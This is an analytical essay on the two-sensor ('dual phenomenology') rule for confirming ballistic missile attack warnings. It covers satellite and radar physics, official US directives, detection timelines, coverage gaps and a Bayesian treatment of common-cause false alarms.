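# Dual phenomenology: confirming missile attack warnings with two kinds of sensor

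## What the two-sensor rule requires

In US missile warning, dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a reported ballistic missile attack with two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, or phenomenologies. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile. If both kinds detect the same launch, the officers who assess the warning can report it with high confidence. If only one does, the cause may be a missile, but it may also be a solar reflection, a rocket body falling out of orbit or an equipment fault.

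NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, routinely receives launch reports. It is a joint US-Canadian command whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine by Air Force lieutenant colonel Richard Cammarota, described how these reports were handled. The sensor automatically sent its data to NORAD's underground centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The command director there contacted the sensor sites, the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference with the other command posts, and the director told everyone on the line whether the missile threatened North America.

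To answer, the director had to decide whether to believe the report. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, lists the checks available inside the mountain. One office called the sensor site to ask whether the site itself had registered a launch. Another compared the object with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space, a third reported any solar activity, and an intelligence office provided relevant information, such as notice of a scheduled test. These checks can expose a bad report, but they all concern a single detection. Dual phenomenology requires a second detection from a different kind of sensor.

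### The warning system

The sensors, computers, links and command centres that carry such a report make up the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system, or ITW/AA. It serves the wider system of nuclear command, control and communications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) defines the purpose of that wider system as enabling the president to make informed and executable nuclear decisions.

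The satellites carry infrared sensors of two generations, the older Defense Support Program and the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), some satellites watch constantly from geosynchronous orbit, while others follow long elliptical orbits and watch a smaller area part of the time. Other sensors in orbit look for nuclear detonations. On the ground, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016) lists six radar sites, in California, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Alaska, Greenland and England. A seventh radar, Cobra Dane in the Aleutian Islands, supplies data for missile defence, but Space Operations Command does not assign it to the warning mission.

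The crews send their data to missile warning centres under US Space Command and to NORAD's command centre. Those centres turn the data into warnings and threat assessments for the US president and secretary of defense, Canada's prime minister and chief of defence staff, and the commanders of US forces around the world.

### What counts as a second sensor

Marsh defines dual phenomenology as the use of "different types or families of sensors to detect the same launch" and says its purpose is to make it less likely that anyone mistakes a natural event for an enemy missile. Marsh's work is a student thesis with no official authority, but it closely follows the language of two senators who had investigated the system five years earlier. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called dual phenomenology a "fundamental and critical design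 feature" that had been in place for many years, and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data.

The two sensors must belong to different families, which rules out several arrangements that look like confirmation. Two infrared satellites that watch the same plume from different angles give what US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) calls stereo coverage. This helps to locate the missile in three dimensions, but a misleading source of heat could cause a false detection by both satellites. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officers at three command posts had two computations of any submarine missile attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD, but both used data from the same sensors. The communications network also sends each report over more than one path in case one fails, and the receiving computer discards the duplicate so that the same event isn't processed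 twice.

The two sensors must detect the same launch, so their reports have to agree roughly on where the missile came from and where it will land. Marsh points out that satellites and ground stations view the world from different places, so a satellite may locate a launch in one spot and a radar in another, and the system may then display one launch as two. Even in its oldest form, the rule therefore requires a person or software to match the two reports before they can confirm each other.

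According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the radars also independently confirm whether a launch signature from the satellites is an inbound threat. The satellite's first report does not establish this, since a test shot is a real launch too. Marsh therefore considers a threat confirmed only when both kinds of sensor have detected the missile and its predicted impact point is in friendly territory.

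### The official texts and their standing

The plainest recent statement of the rule comes from Space Operations Command, the part of the US Space Force that prepares the sensor crews. Its *HQ Space Delta 4* (2022), also known as Mission Directive 400, describes the infrared satellites and the ground radars as "separate and distinct systems" that contribute to attack confirmation, and adds that satellite outputs "or radar data cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Four days later the command issued Mission Directive 401, for the squadrons that operate the sensors. The corresponding sentence there covers only the satellites. The command gave no reason for the difference, and it would be rash to conclude that a radar alone suffices under Mission Directive 401 but not under Mission Directive 400.

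"Strategic warning" is ambiguous here, because military writers also use it for evidence from outside the missile sensors that hostilities may be coming, which is better called intelligence warning. If the term has that meaning in Directive 400, the sentence could mean that sensors need support from intelligence rather than from each other. The context suggests otherwise, because the sentence begins by describing satellites and radars as separate and stating what each contributes to confirming an attack. Even so, the sentence describes what the sensors can establish, in a document that sets out the mission of the units that run them. It is not an order to the NORAD commander or the president.

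STRATCOM's Strategic Instruction 534-16, issued on 26 September 2011, is a longer and older text on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a censored copy of its 111 pages under the Freedom of Information Act in November 2018. In July 2026 the institute's director published a close reading, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). According to this analysis, STRATCOM defines "warning coverage" as the system's ability to provide dual phenomenology detection of missiles launched from land and from submarines.

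That definition relies on quite coarse grades. STRATCOM rates the infrared and radar systems separately by the share of a defined threat area that each covers: red for less than 25 per cent, yellow from 25 up to 75, and green for 75 or more. A system can therefore be rated green with up to a quarter of the area uncovered, and the second kind of sensor might never detect a missile from that part. In this usage, dual phenomenology is a capability that the hardware provides to varying degrees from day to day, not a rule for what a commander should conclude.

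STRATCOM also concedes in the instruction that more sensors and better procedures will not remove false reports. It divides warning into detection, discrimination (sorting threatening events from harmless ones) and notification, and accepts that each produces anomalous reports at a rate operators can adjust but not reduce to zero. Hayes contrasts this with the instruction's repeated demand that warning be "unambiguous", and thinks a system designed on the assumption of unambiguous information is likely to mislead its users. His objection has force if "unambiguous" describes the data. But if it is a standard the data must meet before anyone reports an attack as confirmed, the demand is compatible with accepting that false reports will occur, and together they imply the need for a second kind of sensor.

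The public copy of the instruction omits the ten measures by which analysts judge theater warning and the details of how warning would continue if both main satellite processing sites failed. Hayes infers that the measures include the time taken to obtain dual phenomenology. He allows that newer procedures may have replaced the whole document, but argues that the basic design has lasted. Some details are out of date. In 2011 STRATCOM listed an older model of radar in Alaska and Massachusetts, but by December 2022 Space Operations Command listed the upgraded model at both sites. The missile warning centres had also come under US Space Command by then.

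Other documents rank above these texts, but the public cannot read them in full. The Inspector General's 2016 report cites a presidential policy directive, a Defense Department directive and an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as sources of the radars' requirements. The version released in 2018 names these documents but redacts the finding that applies them. The public evidence therefore supports describing dual phenomenology as a long-standing design principle and a current operational standard, but it does not reveal the exact wording of the highest-level requirement, if one exists.

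### What the rule governs

A single kind of sensor can start the process. In Marsh's model, a satellite detection alone lets any of four command posts call the first conference. If the sensor site confirms that it has the same launch on its display, the NORAD commander moves to a more senior conference without waiting for radar. The commander then gives a confidence assessment, which states how strongly they believe the reported attack is real. Confirmation by more than one kind of sensor lets the commander say "high confidence".

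Marsh is not entirely consistent about what happens without a second detection. In one passage, the commander calls the last and most serious conference, which brings in the president, only after a high-confidence assessment. In Marsh's worked timelines, the conference goes ahead with or without a second detection, and the president is told whether confidence is "high" or "low". The timelines are probably the better guide to the system's logic, since a radar may need several more minutes to pick up the missile, and a president who heard nothing until then would lose that time.

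Cammarota wrote that no significant action followed a satellite sighting until a source other than the satellites had verified it, except where there was "early, substantial single-source evidence". He did not define "substantial". A large raid might qualify, because many simultaneous launches are harder to explain away than one. Marsh makes that argument about raid size, but does not apply it to this exception.

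What the rule requires also depends on which actions count as significant. STRATCOM lists protecting forces and using them as separate decisions that the warning supports. Moving bomber crews to their aircraft, or even sending the bombers up to wait, is reversible, and commanders have accepted it on thin evidence. Two-sensor confirmation matters most for the decision to launch land-based missiles, which cannot be recalled, and it affects that decision by changing what the president is told about the evidence.

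The two-sensor rule does not necessarily mean that a president must have two detections before ordering a launch. Marsh distinguishes launch-under-attack, in which the United States fires some of its threatened missiles after a high-confidence warning from both sensor families, from launch-on-warning, in which it fires on a low-confidence warning from one. Marsh wrote that the country had the first policy and not the second. The National Security Archive (2019) draws the line differently, describing both postures as entering the US war plan and official employment policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Even on Marsh's terms, the decision rests entirely with the president. Marsh expects any president to be reluctant to retaliate on low confidence, but this is a prediction about judgement under pressure, not a legal bar. Marsh also expects that missiles from a submarine close to the coast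 might force the choice before a radar could confirm the warning.

The Atlantic Council (2024) calls the president "the only use-approval authority" for nuclear weapons. None of Directive 400, Hayes's account of SI 534-16, the Senate report and Marsh's thesis contains a provision that forbids a president from acting on a warning from only one kind of sensor, though a statute or classified order might contain one. As far as these documents show, dual phenomenology is a standard of evidence for the people who advise the president.

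### Where speed comes first

The same satellites serve a second system, theater warning, which tells forces and allies in a region that a shorter-range missile may be heading for them. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, regional commanders have adopted a policy that SI 534-16 calls "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one. STRATCOM acknowledges that this means "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a theater message. In a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. If the report proves false, the crew sends a cancellation.

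Theater users can accept a greater risk of false alarms because they use warnings mainly for passive defence, such as taking shelter, where a false alarm does far less harm than a missed missile. A false report of an attack on North America could contribute to a nuclear launch, which a cancellation message could not undo. Requiring a second sensor therefore reflects a judgment about which error is worse. The theater network is formally separate from ITW/AA, but one SBIRS control station supplies both, and Hayes warns that a fault could spread from one to the other.

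### The question that sensor fusion raises

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one track, classification or score. A system can assess the data from each type of sensor separately and then combine the results, or it can feed all the data into a single model from the start.

Some data fusion is compatible with the two-sensor rule. In Marsh's day the system already merged reports from several satellites into one message, but those reports all came from infrared sensors, so radar could still provide a separate confirmation. The problem arises when software merges infrared data with radar data. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China's interest in fusing different types of sensor, and optimism there about using artificial intelligence to judge false alarms, could undermine any practice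 of dual phenomenology. Any country that relies on two detections faces the question of whether a single score, produced by a trained model from both kinds of data, gives the officer reading it two confirmations or only one result that both sensors influenced.

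## What satellites and radars detect, and when

### Infrared satellites

A missile's rocket motor burns for only the first few minutes of flight, but during that time its exhaust plume emits strong infrared radiation. Richelson (2013), in *Space-Based Early Warning*, traces the idea of using this radiation for warning to a 1955 RAND Corporation study, which suggested that a satellite might detect it. The main doubt was whether a sensor in orbit could distinguish a plume from the bright Earth behind it, since sunlit clouds also reflect infrared. A test satellite largely resolved this doubt in May 1963, when it detected Minuteman and Polaris missiles that the United States had launched partly to test it.

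Each Defense Support Program satellite carries a telescope that focuses infrared radiation onto an array of detector cells, 2,000 in the first model and 6,000 in the last. The array scans the Earth repeatedly, and each cell records the brightness of a small patch. A launch appears as a new bright spot that moves from one scan to the next. SBIRS, the newer system, has one sensor that scans and another that can dwell on a chosen area. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), a think tank that advocates air and space power, the second sensor revisits its targets faster and is more sensitive.

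A single satellite measures the direction to the plume, its motion across the field of view and its brightness, but not its distance. Software on the ground estimates the missile's launch point and heading from these data.

The signal fades when the missile's motor stops. According to Marsh, an intercontinental missile accelerates for several hundred seconds and reaches about 7 kilometres a second at a height of about 200 kilometres. A small manoeuvring stage with a much fainter exhaust then releases the warheads, which coast for about 1,000 seconds. The warning satellites therefore detect missiles rather than warheads, and can use only the powered part of the flight to estimate where a missile is going. Satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, view the polar regions poorly. Sensors in elliptical orbits provide most of the missing coverage.

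Many things besides missiles are hot or bright in the infrared. Richelson reports that the Defense Support Program has detected Soviet Backfire bombers, aircraft crashes, exploding ammunition dumps, industrial processes and infrared reflected from spacecraft. Hayes adds jet afterburners, and Space Operations Command notes that civilian agencies use the satellites to study wildfires and geological activity. Motion rules out most of these, because fires stay in place and aircraft do not accelerate into space. Reflected sunlight is harder to rule out, because a glint off a cloud can appear suddenly and shift as the satellite, cloud and Sun change their relative positions.

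### Early-warning radars

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and detects the part that a solid object reflects. The echo's delay gives the object's distance, at 150 kilometres for each thousandth of a second. The direction of the beam gives the bearing and elevation, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar. Repeated measurements give the object's track.

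Once a warhead is coasting above the atmosphere, gravity alone determines its path, so tracking a short stretch of it accurately is enough to calculate the rest. A computer extends the path forward to an impact point and time, and backward to a launch point. A radar can therefore check a satellite's report of the launch point without using the satellite's data.

Today's warning radars are phased arrays. Each has flat faces covered with small antennas, and a computer steers the beam by adjusting the timing of the antennas' signals instead of turning a dish. One radar can search for new objects while tracking many others, and Space Operations Command says its radars can track thousands. The radars work through cloud and in darkness, and a cold warhead reflects a pulse as well as a warm one.

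The main limitation of radars is that they cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines. A radar may also have trouble telling a warhead from a fragment of the rocket that carried it. Marsh warns that four or five missiles can look like 30 when debris is present.

Objects in orbit are the most common source of confusion. Operators check them against a catalogue, but it does not contain the fragments of a satellite that has just broken up. The Moon can also return an echo, which arrives about two and a half seconds after the pulse. A computer that matches this echo to a later pulse will calculate a distance of thousands of kilometres instead of hundreds of thousands. Aurora also causes confusion, because the charged particles that produce it leave patches of ionised gas that scatter radio waves. Interference from other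 transmitters can also look like an echo.

### Why the errors rarely coincide

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites together as background noise, but does not specify which sensor each affects. For most of them, this can be worked out from the physics. An infrared satellite can detect the heat of a forest fire, but the fire is on the ground, far below the horizon of a radar in Greenland. A radar can mistime an echo from the Moon, but an infrared telescope cannot, because it transmits no pulse. Sunlight glinting off a cloud gives a radar nothing solid to detect.

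A few events other than missile launches can affect both satellites and radars. A spent rocket stage falling out of orbit reflects radio waves and glows as it enters the atmosphere. The two reports should still differ on its origin, because the radar's track leads back around the Earth rather than to a launch site. A solar storm can strengthen the aurora and send charged particles into a satellite's detectors. A nuclear explosion at high altitude would produce intense infrared radiation and disturb the air through which the radar beams pass.

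The largest source of false alarms common to satellites and radars is a real rocket that is not part of an attack. Both sensors report it correctly, so their agreement shows only that a launch took place. STRATCOM handles part of this problem in advance by sorting US, Canadian and cooperative launches into three types. Type 1 and Type 2 launches will probably be detected, but only Type 1 launches could become reportable events. Type 3 covers small research rockets, which the sensors might detect but probably will not. When a foreign launch comes without notice, officers depend on the predicted impact point to judge whether it is an attack.

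### The timeline in 1985

A satellite detects a missile at the start of its flight, but a radar usually can't detect it until later. Marsh estimated the delay in 1985 by dividing an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight into stages.

Within 30 seconds of launch, the satellites send a "quick look" report of a possible launch. Over the next minute and a half they send a fuller report with the probable launch point and direction, completing the first detection at about two minutes. The system takes another half minute to label the event a threat or not. The second detection, by radar, follows three to seven minutes later, depending on the trajectory and on which radar is in position. Confirmation comes between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, and Marsh allows the NORAD commander another half minute to assess it.

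Marsh then applied the same intervals to a submarine-launched missile with a flight of only 12 minutes. The results in the table do not allow for the time conferences take. Marsh thought sending, checking and carrying out a launch order would take at least three minutes, and more realistically six.

| Stage in Marsh's 1985 estimate | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
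| Satellite report complete | 2 minutes after launch | 2 minutes after launch |
| System labels it a threat or not | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Radar detects it | 5.5 to 9.5 minutes | 5.5 to 9.5 minutes |
| Commander finishes assessment | 6 to 10 minutes | 6 to 10 minutes |
| Time left for the president if a launch order takes 3 minutes | 21 to 17 minutes | 3 minutes to none |
| Time left if a launch order takes 6 minutes | 18 to 14 minutes | None |

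Waiting for the radar takes a few of the about 20 minutes the president has in an intercontinental attack, but it can take all the available time in an attack from submarines.

Marsh's submarine figures are questionable, however. Elsewhere, the thesis says that the coastal radars, then called Pave Paws, detect submarine-launched missiles two to five minutes after launch, which conflicts with the 5.5-minute minimum taken from the intercontinental case. Marsh also argues that the radar delay grows when a submarine fires from 500 miles offshore instead of 1,000, because the missile would fly a higher arc. This is doubtful, because a closer, more steeply climbing missile should rise above a coastal radar's horizon sooner.

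### Checking the timeline against the horizon

We can roughly check these numbers with geometry. On a smooth Earth, ignoring the slight bending of radio waves, a radar has a line of sight to an object 1,000 kilometres high out to about 3,400 kilometres along the ground, and to an object 200 kilometres high out to about 1,600 kilometres. If the radar's lowest beam points three degrees above the horizontal, these distances shrink to about 3,000 and 1,300 kilometres.

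Russia's western missile fields are very roughly 5,000 kilometres from the radar in Greenland. If a missile launched from that distance flew towards the radar with the speed and height that Marsh gives, and its motor burned for three to five minutes, it would rise into the radar's view about 7.5 to 10 minutes after launch. The radar in England is less than half as far from the westernmost field and could detect a missile from there about two minutes sooner. Marsh's range of 5.5 to 9.5 minutes is therefore plausible, but the later half looks more typical for a missile crossing the Arctic.

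The geometry supports Marsh's other figure for submarine-launched missiles. A missile fired towards a coastal radar from 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) offshore needs to climb only 150 to 200 kilometres before the radar can see it. It would reach that height around the end of its powered flight, three or four minutes after launch. If the radar detects it at four minutes, the president has about four and a half minutes to decide if a launch order takes three minutes, or one and a half if it takes six. That is very little time, but the radar's confirmation would not always come too late to affect the decision.

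The equipment has changed since 1985. SBIRS probably delivers a first report sooner than the older satellites did, and all the northern sites now have phased arrays. Better electronics shorten the time between the first echo and a usable track, but they do not shorten the wait for the missile to clear the horizon. The six sites are also essentially the same as in 1985.

Marsh listed two radars in the southern United States that supplemented the detection of submarine-launched missiles from the Gulf of Mexico, but these are gone. Space Operations Command's 2022 directive lists no warning radar there and describes coverage as complete only for the polar approach. A missile from the south might still cross the edge of another radar's field of view, but radar would probably detect it later than a missile launched off either coast, and might not detect it at all.

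### What the coverage grades leave out

Such gaps should appear in STRATCOM's red, yellow and green coverage grades. STRATCOM bases its rating of dual phenomenology coverage on both the infrared and radar grades.

The grades are a weak guide to how much of the area both kinds of sensor cover. If satellites and radars each cover 75 per cent of the area, both grades are green, but the overlap could be as little as half the area. If each covers 45 per cent, both grades are yellow, and there might be no overlap. The grades also do not show where the gaps are, which an officer has to know to tell whether a second detection is possible.

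STRATCOM sets a stricter condition for the theater system, which warns regional forces of shorter-range missiles. An area is green only if two infrared satellites cover all of it. STRATCOM grades each part of the system by the worst of its ratings for sensors, processors and communications. Crews must immediately report any change in capability that lasts, or that they expect to last, more than two minutes. These rules give an officer a much better idea of the infrared coverage, but they do not require a radar.

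### Missiles that arrive under the radar

An attacker can delay radar detection by using a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than the path that carries the missile farthest for a given amount of fuel. Marsh notes this delay but adds that the warhead heats up more and loses accuracy. A missile that stays below 100 kilometres remains hidden from the radar until it is about 1,100 kilometres away. The satellite still detects the motor on time, so the commander must wait longer with only the satellite's evidence.

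Hypersonic gliders extend that period much further. A rocket accelerates the glider, which then separates and flies without power through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. According to the Mitchell Institute, some hypersonic missiles fly at 30 to 50 kilometres or lower. A glider at 40 kilometres doesn't rise above a radar's horizon until it is about 700 kilometres away, and if the radar's lowest beam points three degrees up, the glider doesn't enter the beam until about 450 kilometres. At 5 kilometres a second, it would cover 700 kilometres in less than two and a half minutes.

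It is also harder to predict where a glider will land. A coasting warhead's path can be calculated from radar data because only gravity acts on it, whereas a glider can turn. The Mitchell Institute compares gliders with the Space Shuttle, which was designed to be able to land 2,000 kilometres to the side of its orbital path. Two sensors might therefore confirm a launch without showing which country was the target.

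Experts disagree about how well current satellites track gliders. The Mitchell Institute, which was arguing for new satellites, wrote that SBIRS cannot detect or track them after they separate from the booster. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, more cautiously describes hypersonic weapons as "not easily detected, identified, or tracked" by current space-based systems. Colonel Ernest Schmitt, who commanded the crews of the warning satellites and radars, was more optimistic. He said on a panel in March 2025 that changes to software and tactics had given the existing systems considerable ability against the newer threats, but he gave no figures (transcript in Air & Space Forces Association, *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats*, 2025). The three accounts differ about the rest of the flight, but all are compatible with a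 satellite detecting the booster, which is the first half of the two-sensor rule.

Satellites may not detect cruise missiles, which have engines and wings and fly through the lower atmosphere. According to the Mitchell Institute, they produce too little heat for current satellites to detect. A cruise missile flying at a height of 100 metres stays below the horizon of a ground-level radar until it is about 36 kilometres away. Marsh mentioned cruise missiles in 1985 only as a limiting case for which the country had no policy. The two-sensor rule was built around ballistic missiles, which produce a large plume and then climb into a radar's view, so it offers little help with cruise missiles.

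### The new satellites in 2026

The United States is responding to gliders by putting many more infrared satellites in lower orbits. They will be closer to their targets, and some will look for the heat a glider generates as it moves through the air. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building the low-orbit layer in batches called tranches, each with some satellites that track missiles and others that relay data. According to GAO, the layer will eventually have 300 to 500 satellites or more, and is planned to cost nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029.

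A satellite in low orbit can observe a given part of the Earth for only about ten minutes, and its speed makes it harder to separate a target from the moving background. GAO cites an estimate that global coverage takes 72 satellites in low orbit, compared with eight in medium orbit or four in geosynchronous orbit. The low-orbit satellites last about five years, so they need regular replacement.

Most of this system was not yet working in 2026. The first operational tranche is to have 126 relay satellites and 28 for missile warning and tracking (Albon, 2025, *York delivers 21 satellites for Space Development Agency launch*). A launch on 16 July 2026 brought the relay satellites in orbit to 63 (Space Daily, 2026, *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites*), but the laser links meant to connect them remained unproven. The tracking satellites need working relays to perform their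 full mission. In August the agency's director said that checks on the newest satellites were going faster after a slow start (Jewett, 2026, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*). In June the agency still expected to launch its first operational warning satellites before the end of the year (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lawmakers Push for More New Sensors to Track Hypersonic and Ballistic Missiles*).

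The Space Development Agency has awarded contracts for 72 tracking satellites in Tranche 3, and L3Harris has completed the preliminary design of its 18, according to Aviation Week's *L3Harris Completes Initial Design For SDA Tranche 3 Tracking Sats*. The agency plans to start launching the tranche in 2029 and expects it to bring the tracking layer to full capability. GAO thinks the schedule is at risk because the agency has overestimated how ready some of its technology is and has awarded new contracts every two years regardless of how the earlier satellites perform.

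The medium-orbit layer is smaller, and its first satellites are due to fly in 2027. Space Systems Command's *USSF's Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone* describes an initial group of 12 satellites and 10 more that have passed their critical design review.

The Space Force has proposed cancelling two new satellites for the polar regions because it expects the planned lower layers to cover the same area. Three of the four congressional defence committees had opposed the cancellation by June 2026. The dispute matters for the timeline above because a missile crossing the Arctic passes through that region. But both options rely on infrared satellites, so neither would add a different kind of sensor.

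### Why two satellites are not two phenomenologies

The new layers will often provide stereo coverage of a missile. Each satellite supplies a line along which the source must lie, and it is located where the lines cross. The Space Development Agency's ground software will use these crossing points to turn two-dimensional tracks into three-dimensional ones.

A report from two infrared satellites deserves more confidence than a report from one, because stereo coverage removes some errors. A glint of sunlight travels in a particular direction, so a satellite at a different angle will usually not receive it. A faulty detector affects only one satellite. The two views also give the height of the source, which helps to distinguish a fire on the ground from a rising missile.

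The satellites still all detect heat, however, so if analysts have misjudged what a certain missile's plume looks like, the same mistake will affect how every satellite's data are interpreted. The infrared layers will also share software that processes their data. Colonel Robert Davis, who was responsible for buying many of the new satellites, told the 2025 panel that the low- and medium-orbit systems are mostly independent in space by design, but that their data are combined on the ground.

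The new satellites could provide extra evidence by tracking the heat of a glider's skin after the booster has burned out, which is a better argument for them than their number. The skin is a different source from the plume and is detected later, a sequence that a fire or a glint on a cloud would not produce. This may be the only evidence available while the glider is below every radar's horizon. Both detections are still infrared, though, and could share a detector fault, a processing error or an attack on the satellites' software.

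Colonel Alexander Rasmussen of the Space Development Agency said on the 2025 panel that, for the forces who receive a track, it "almost doesn't matter" whether it comes from a satellite in any orbit, a radar or something else. He was describing how to get a target's position to the people who must defend against it, and he did not claim that infrared satellites alone could confirm a nuclear attack. Space Operations Command's position that satellite output alone is not enough dates from 2022, before the new layers. But that position rests on satellites and radars being separate systems, and adding more infrared satellites would not change that.

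## How much a second sensor adds

The same harmless event rarely triggers false missile reports from both satellites and radars, so a launch that both report is more likely to be real than a launch that only one reports. The size of this difference depends on the chance of an attack before any report arrives, the rate at which each sensor makes false reports, and the share of those false reports that occur on both sensors at once. That share is the hardest of these to measure, and even a small one removes most of the benefit of the second sensor.

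### What one report is worth

A report is good evidence of an attack if it is likely during an attack and unlikely otherwise. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the report if there is an attack by its probability if there is none. It combines the rates of false positives and false negatives, which Paté-Cornell uses to measure the quality of a warning signal in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*.

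Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the prior, the probability that an attack begins in any given half-hour, is one in a million. A sensor has a 0.95 probability of detecting a real attack and a 0.001 probability of making a false report in a half-hour without one. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950. One report therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 950, from about 0.000001 to 0.00095, which is a probability of just under 0.1 per cent.

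Almost every report would be false, even though the sensor catches 95 per cent of attacks, because a million half-hours would contain about one attack and 1,000 false reports.

### What an independent second report adds

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, its report multiplies the odds by 950 again:

0.000001 × 950 × 950 ≈ 0.90

Odds of 0.90 correspond to a probability of 0.90 ÷ 1.90, or about 47 per cent. At these rates, two false reports would coincide about once in 57 years, roughly as often as a real attack would occur, so a double report is about equally likely to be false or real.

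We can multiply the two ratios only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is happening, learning one sensor's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. The reports can still be related overall, since a real attack triggers both. But when there is no attack, the radar's chance of a false report must still be 0.001 even if the satellite has given one.

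The lack of a radar report can also be evidence. In the example, a radar that could have detected the missile reports nothing in 5 per cent of attacks and 99.9 per cent of half-hours without one, so the lack of a report divides the odds of an attack by about 20. If a missile would still be below the radar's horizon or in a coverage gap, the radar would report nothing whether or not there was an attack, and the odds should stay where the satellite's report left them.

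Requiring reports from both sensors raises the share of attacks that go unconfirmed from 5 to nearly 10 per cent, because both detect the same attack only 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Marsh argues that a policy can't make one type of error less likely without making the other more likely. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, therefore calculated the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond under four launch policies. In this example the trade-off is a good one, because the second sensor roughly doubles the missed attacks but cuts false alarms a thousandfold.

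The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the prior were one in 1,000, a single report would raise the probability of an attack to 49 per cent, slightly higher than the probability after two reports with the original prior. Nobody can measure the prior well. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995), warn that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are themselves uncertain. A crisis may raise the true probability of an attack, but RAND notes that it may also make leaders more disposed to launch in response to an apparent attack.

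A second sensor's report also does little to rule out a harmless rocket launch. If harmless launches are 1,000 times as common as attacks and each sensor detects both equally well, a harmless launch is still 1,000 times as likely as an attack after both sensors report a launch.

### When one fault affects both sensors

Safety engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on parallel lines. If they have the same design, workload and surroundings, they are more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

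The simplest way to calculate this is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called beta, comes from causes that make both fail. The NRC, which regulates US nuclear power plants, lists this model in its risk handbook beside two more detailed ones.

Suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's false reports come from a common cause that strikes both, and the other 95 per cent are independent. In a half-hour without an attack:

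- probability of two false reports from a common cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- probability of two false reports by coincidence: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- total: about 0.000051

The probability that both sensors report a real attack is still 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is 0.90 ÷ 0.000051, or about 17,700, instead of 902,500. The odds of an attack are then 0.0177, a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

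The second report multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 19, because once one sensor has made a false report, the chance that the other has too is 5.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

| Share of each sensor's false reports that strike both | Probability of an attack after two reports |
|---|---|
| None | 47 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
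| 10 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| All | 0.09 per cent |

Improving each sensor helps less when some false reports have a common cause. If each sensor's false-report rate fell tenfold, coincidental false reports from both sensors would become 100 times rarer, but those from a common cause would become only ten times rarer. The probability of an attack after two reports would rise to 99 per cent if the sensors' errors were independent, but to only 15 per cent if 5 per cent of false reports had a common cause.

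The 5 per cent figure is only an assumption. An infrared telescope and a radar differ far more than two identical valves do, so the sensors themselves probably share fewer causes of error. But their reports pass through other equipment before an officer sees them, and faults there count too. The model also uses the same error rate for both sensors, which is a simplification. If one sensor makes far fewer false reports than the other, its rate is the upper limit on the rate of false double reports.

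### How reports become dependent

Shared computers and links are the most obvious way for one fault to produce false reports from both sensors. In the 1985 network that Marsh describes, satellites and coastal radars sent their data to all four main command posts, but every other warning sensor reported only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts. A fault in NORAD's computers could therefore have displayed a satellite report and a northern radar report of the same nonexistent missile, and sent the result to the other posts. In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack reached NORAD's regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive. Telephoning the sensor site is a good check on this kind of fault if the site has its own display of the raw detection.

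Cueing, which uses a satellite's detection of a launch to direct a radar's search, can also make the two sensors' reports dependent. It often helps, because a radar searching a small patch of sky has fewer chances to mistake noise for a missile if it keeps its usual threshold, the strength an echo must have before the radar reports it. Lowering the threshold after a satellite's report makes the radar more likely to detect a faint missile, but also more likely to report noise.

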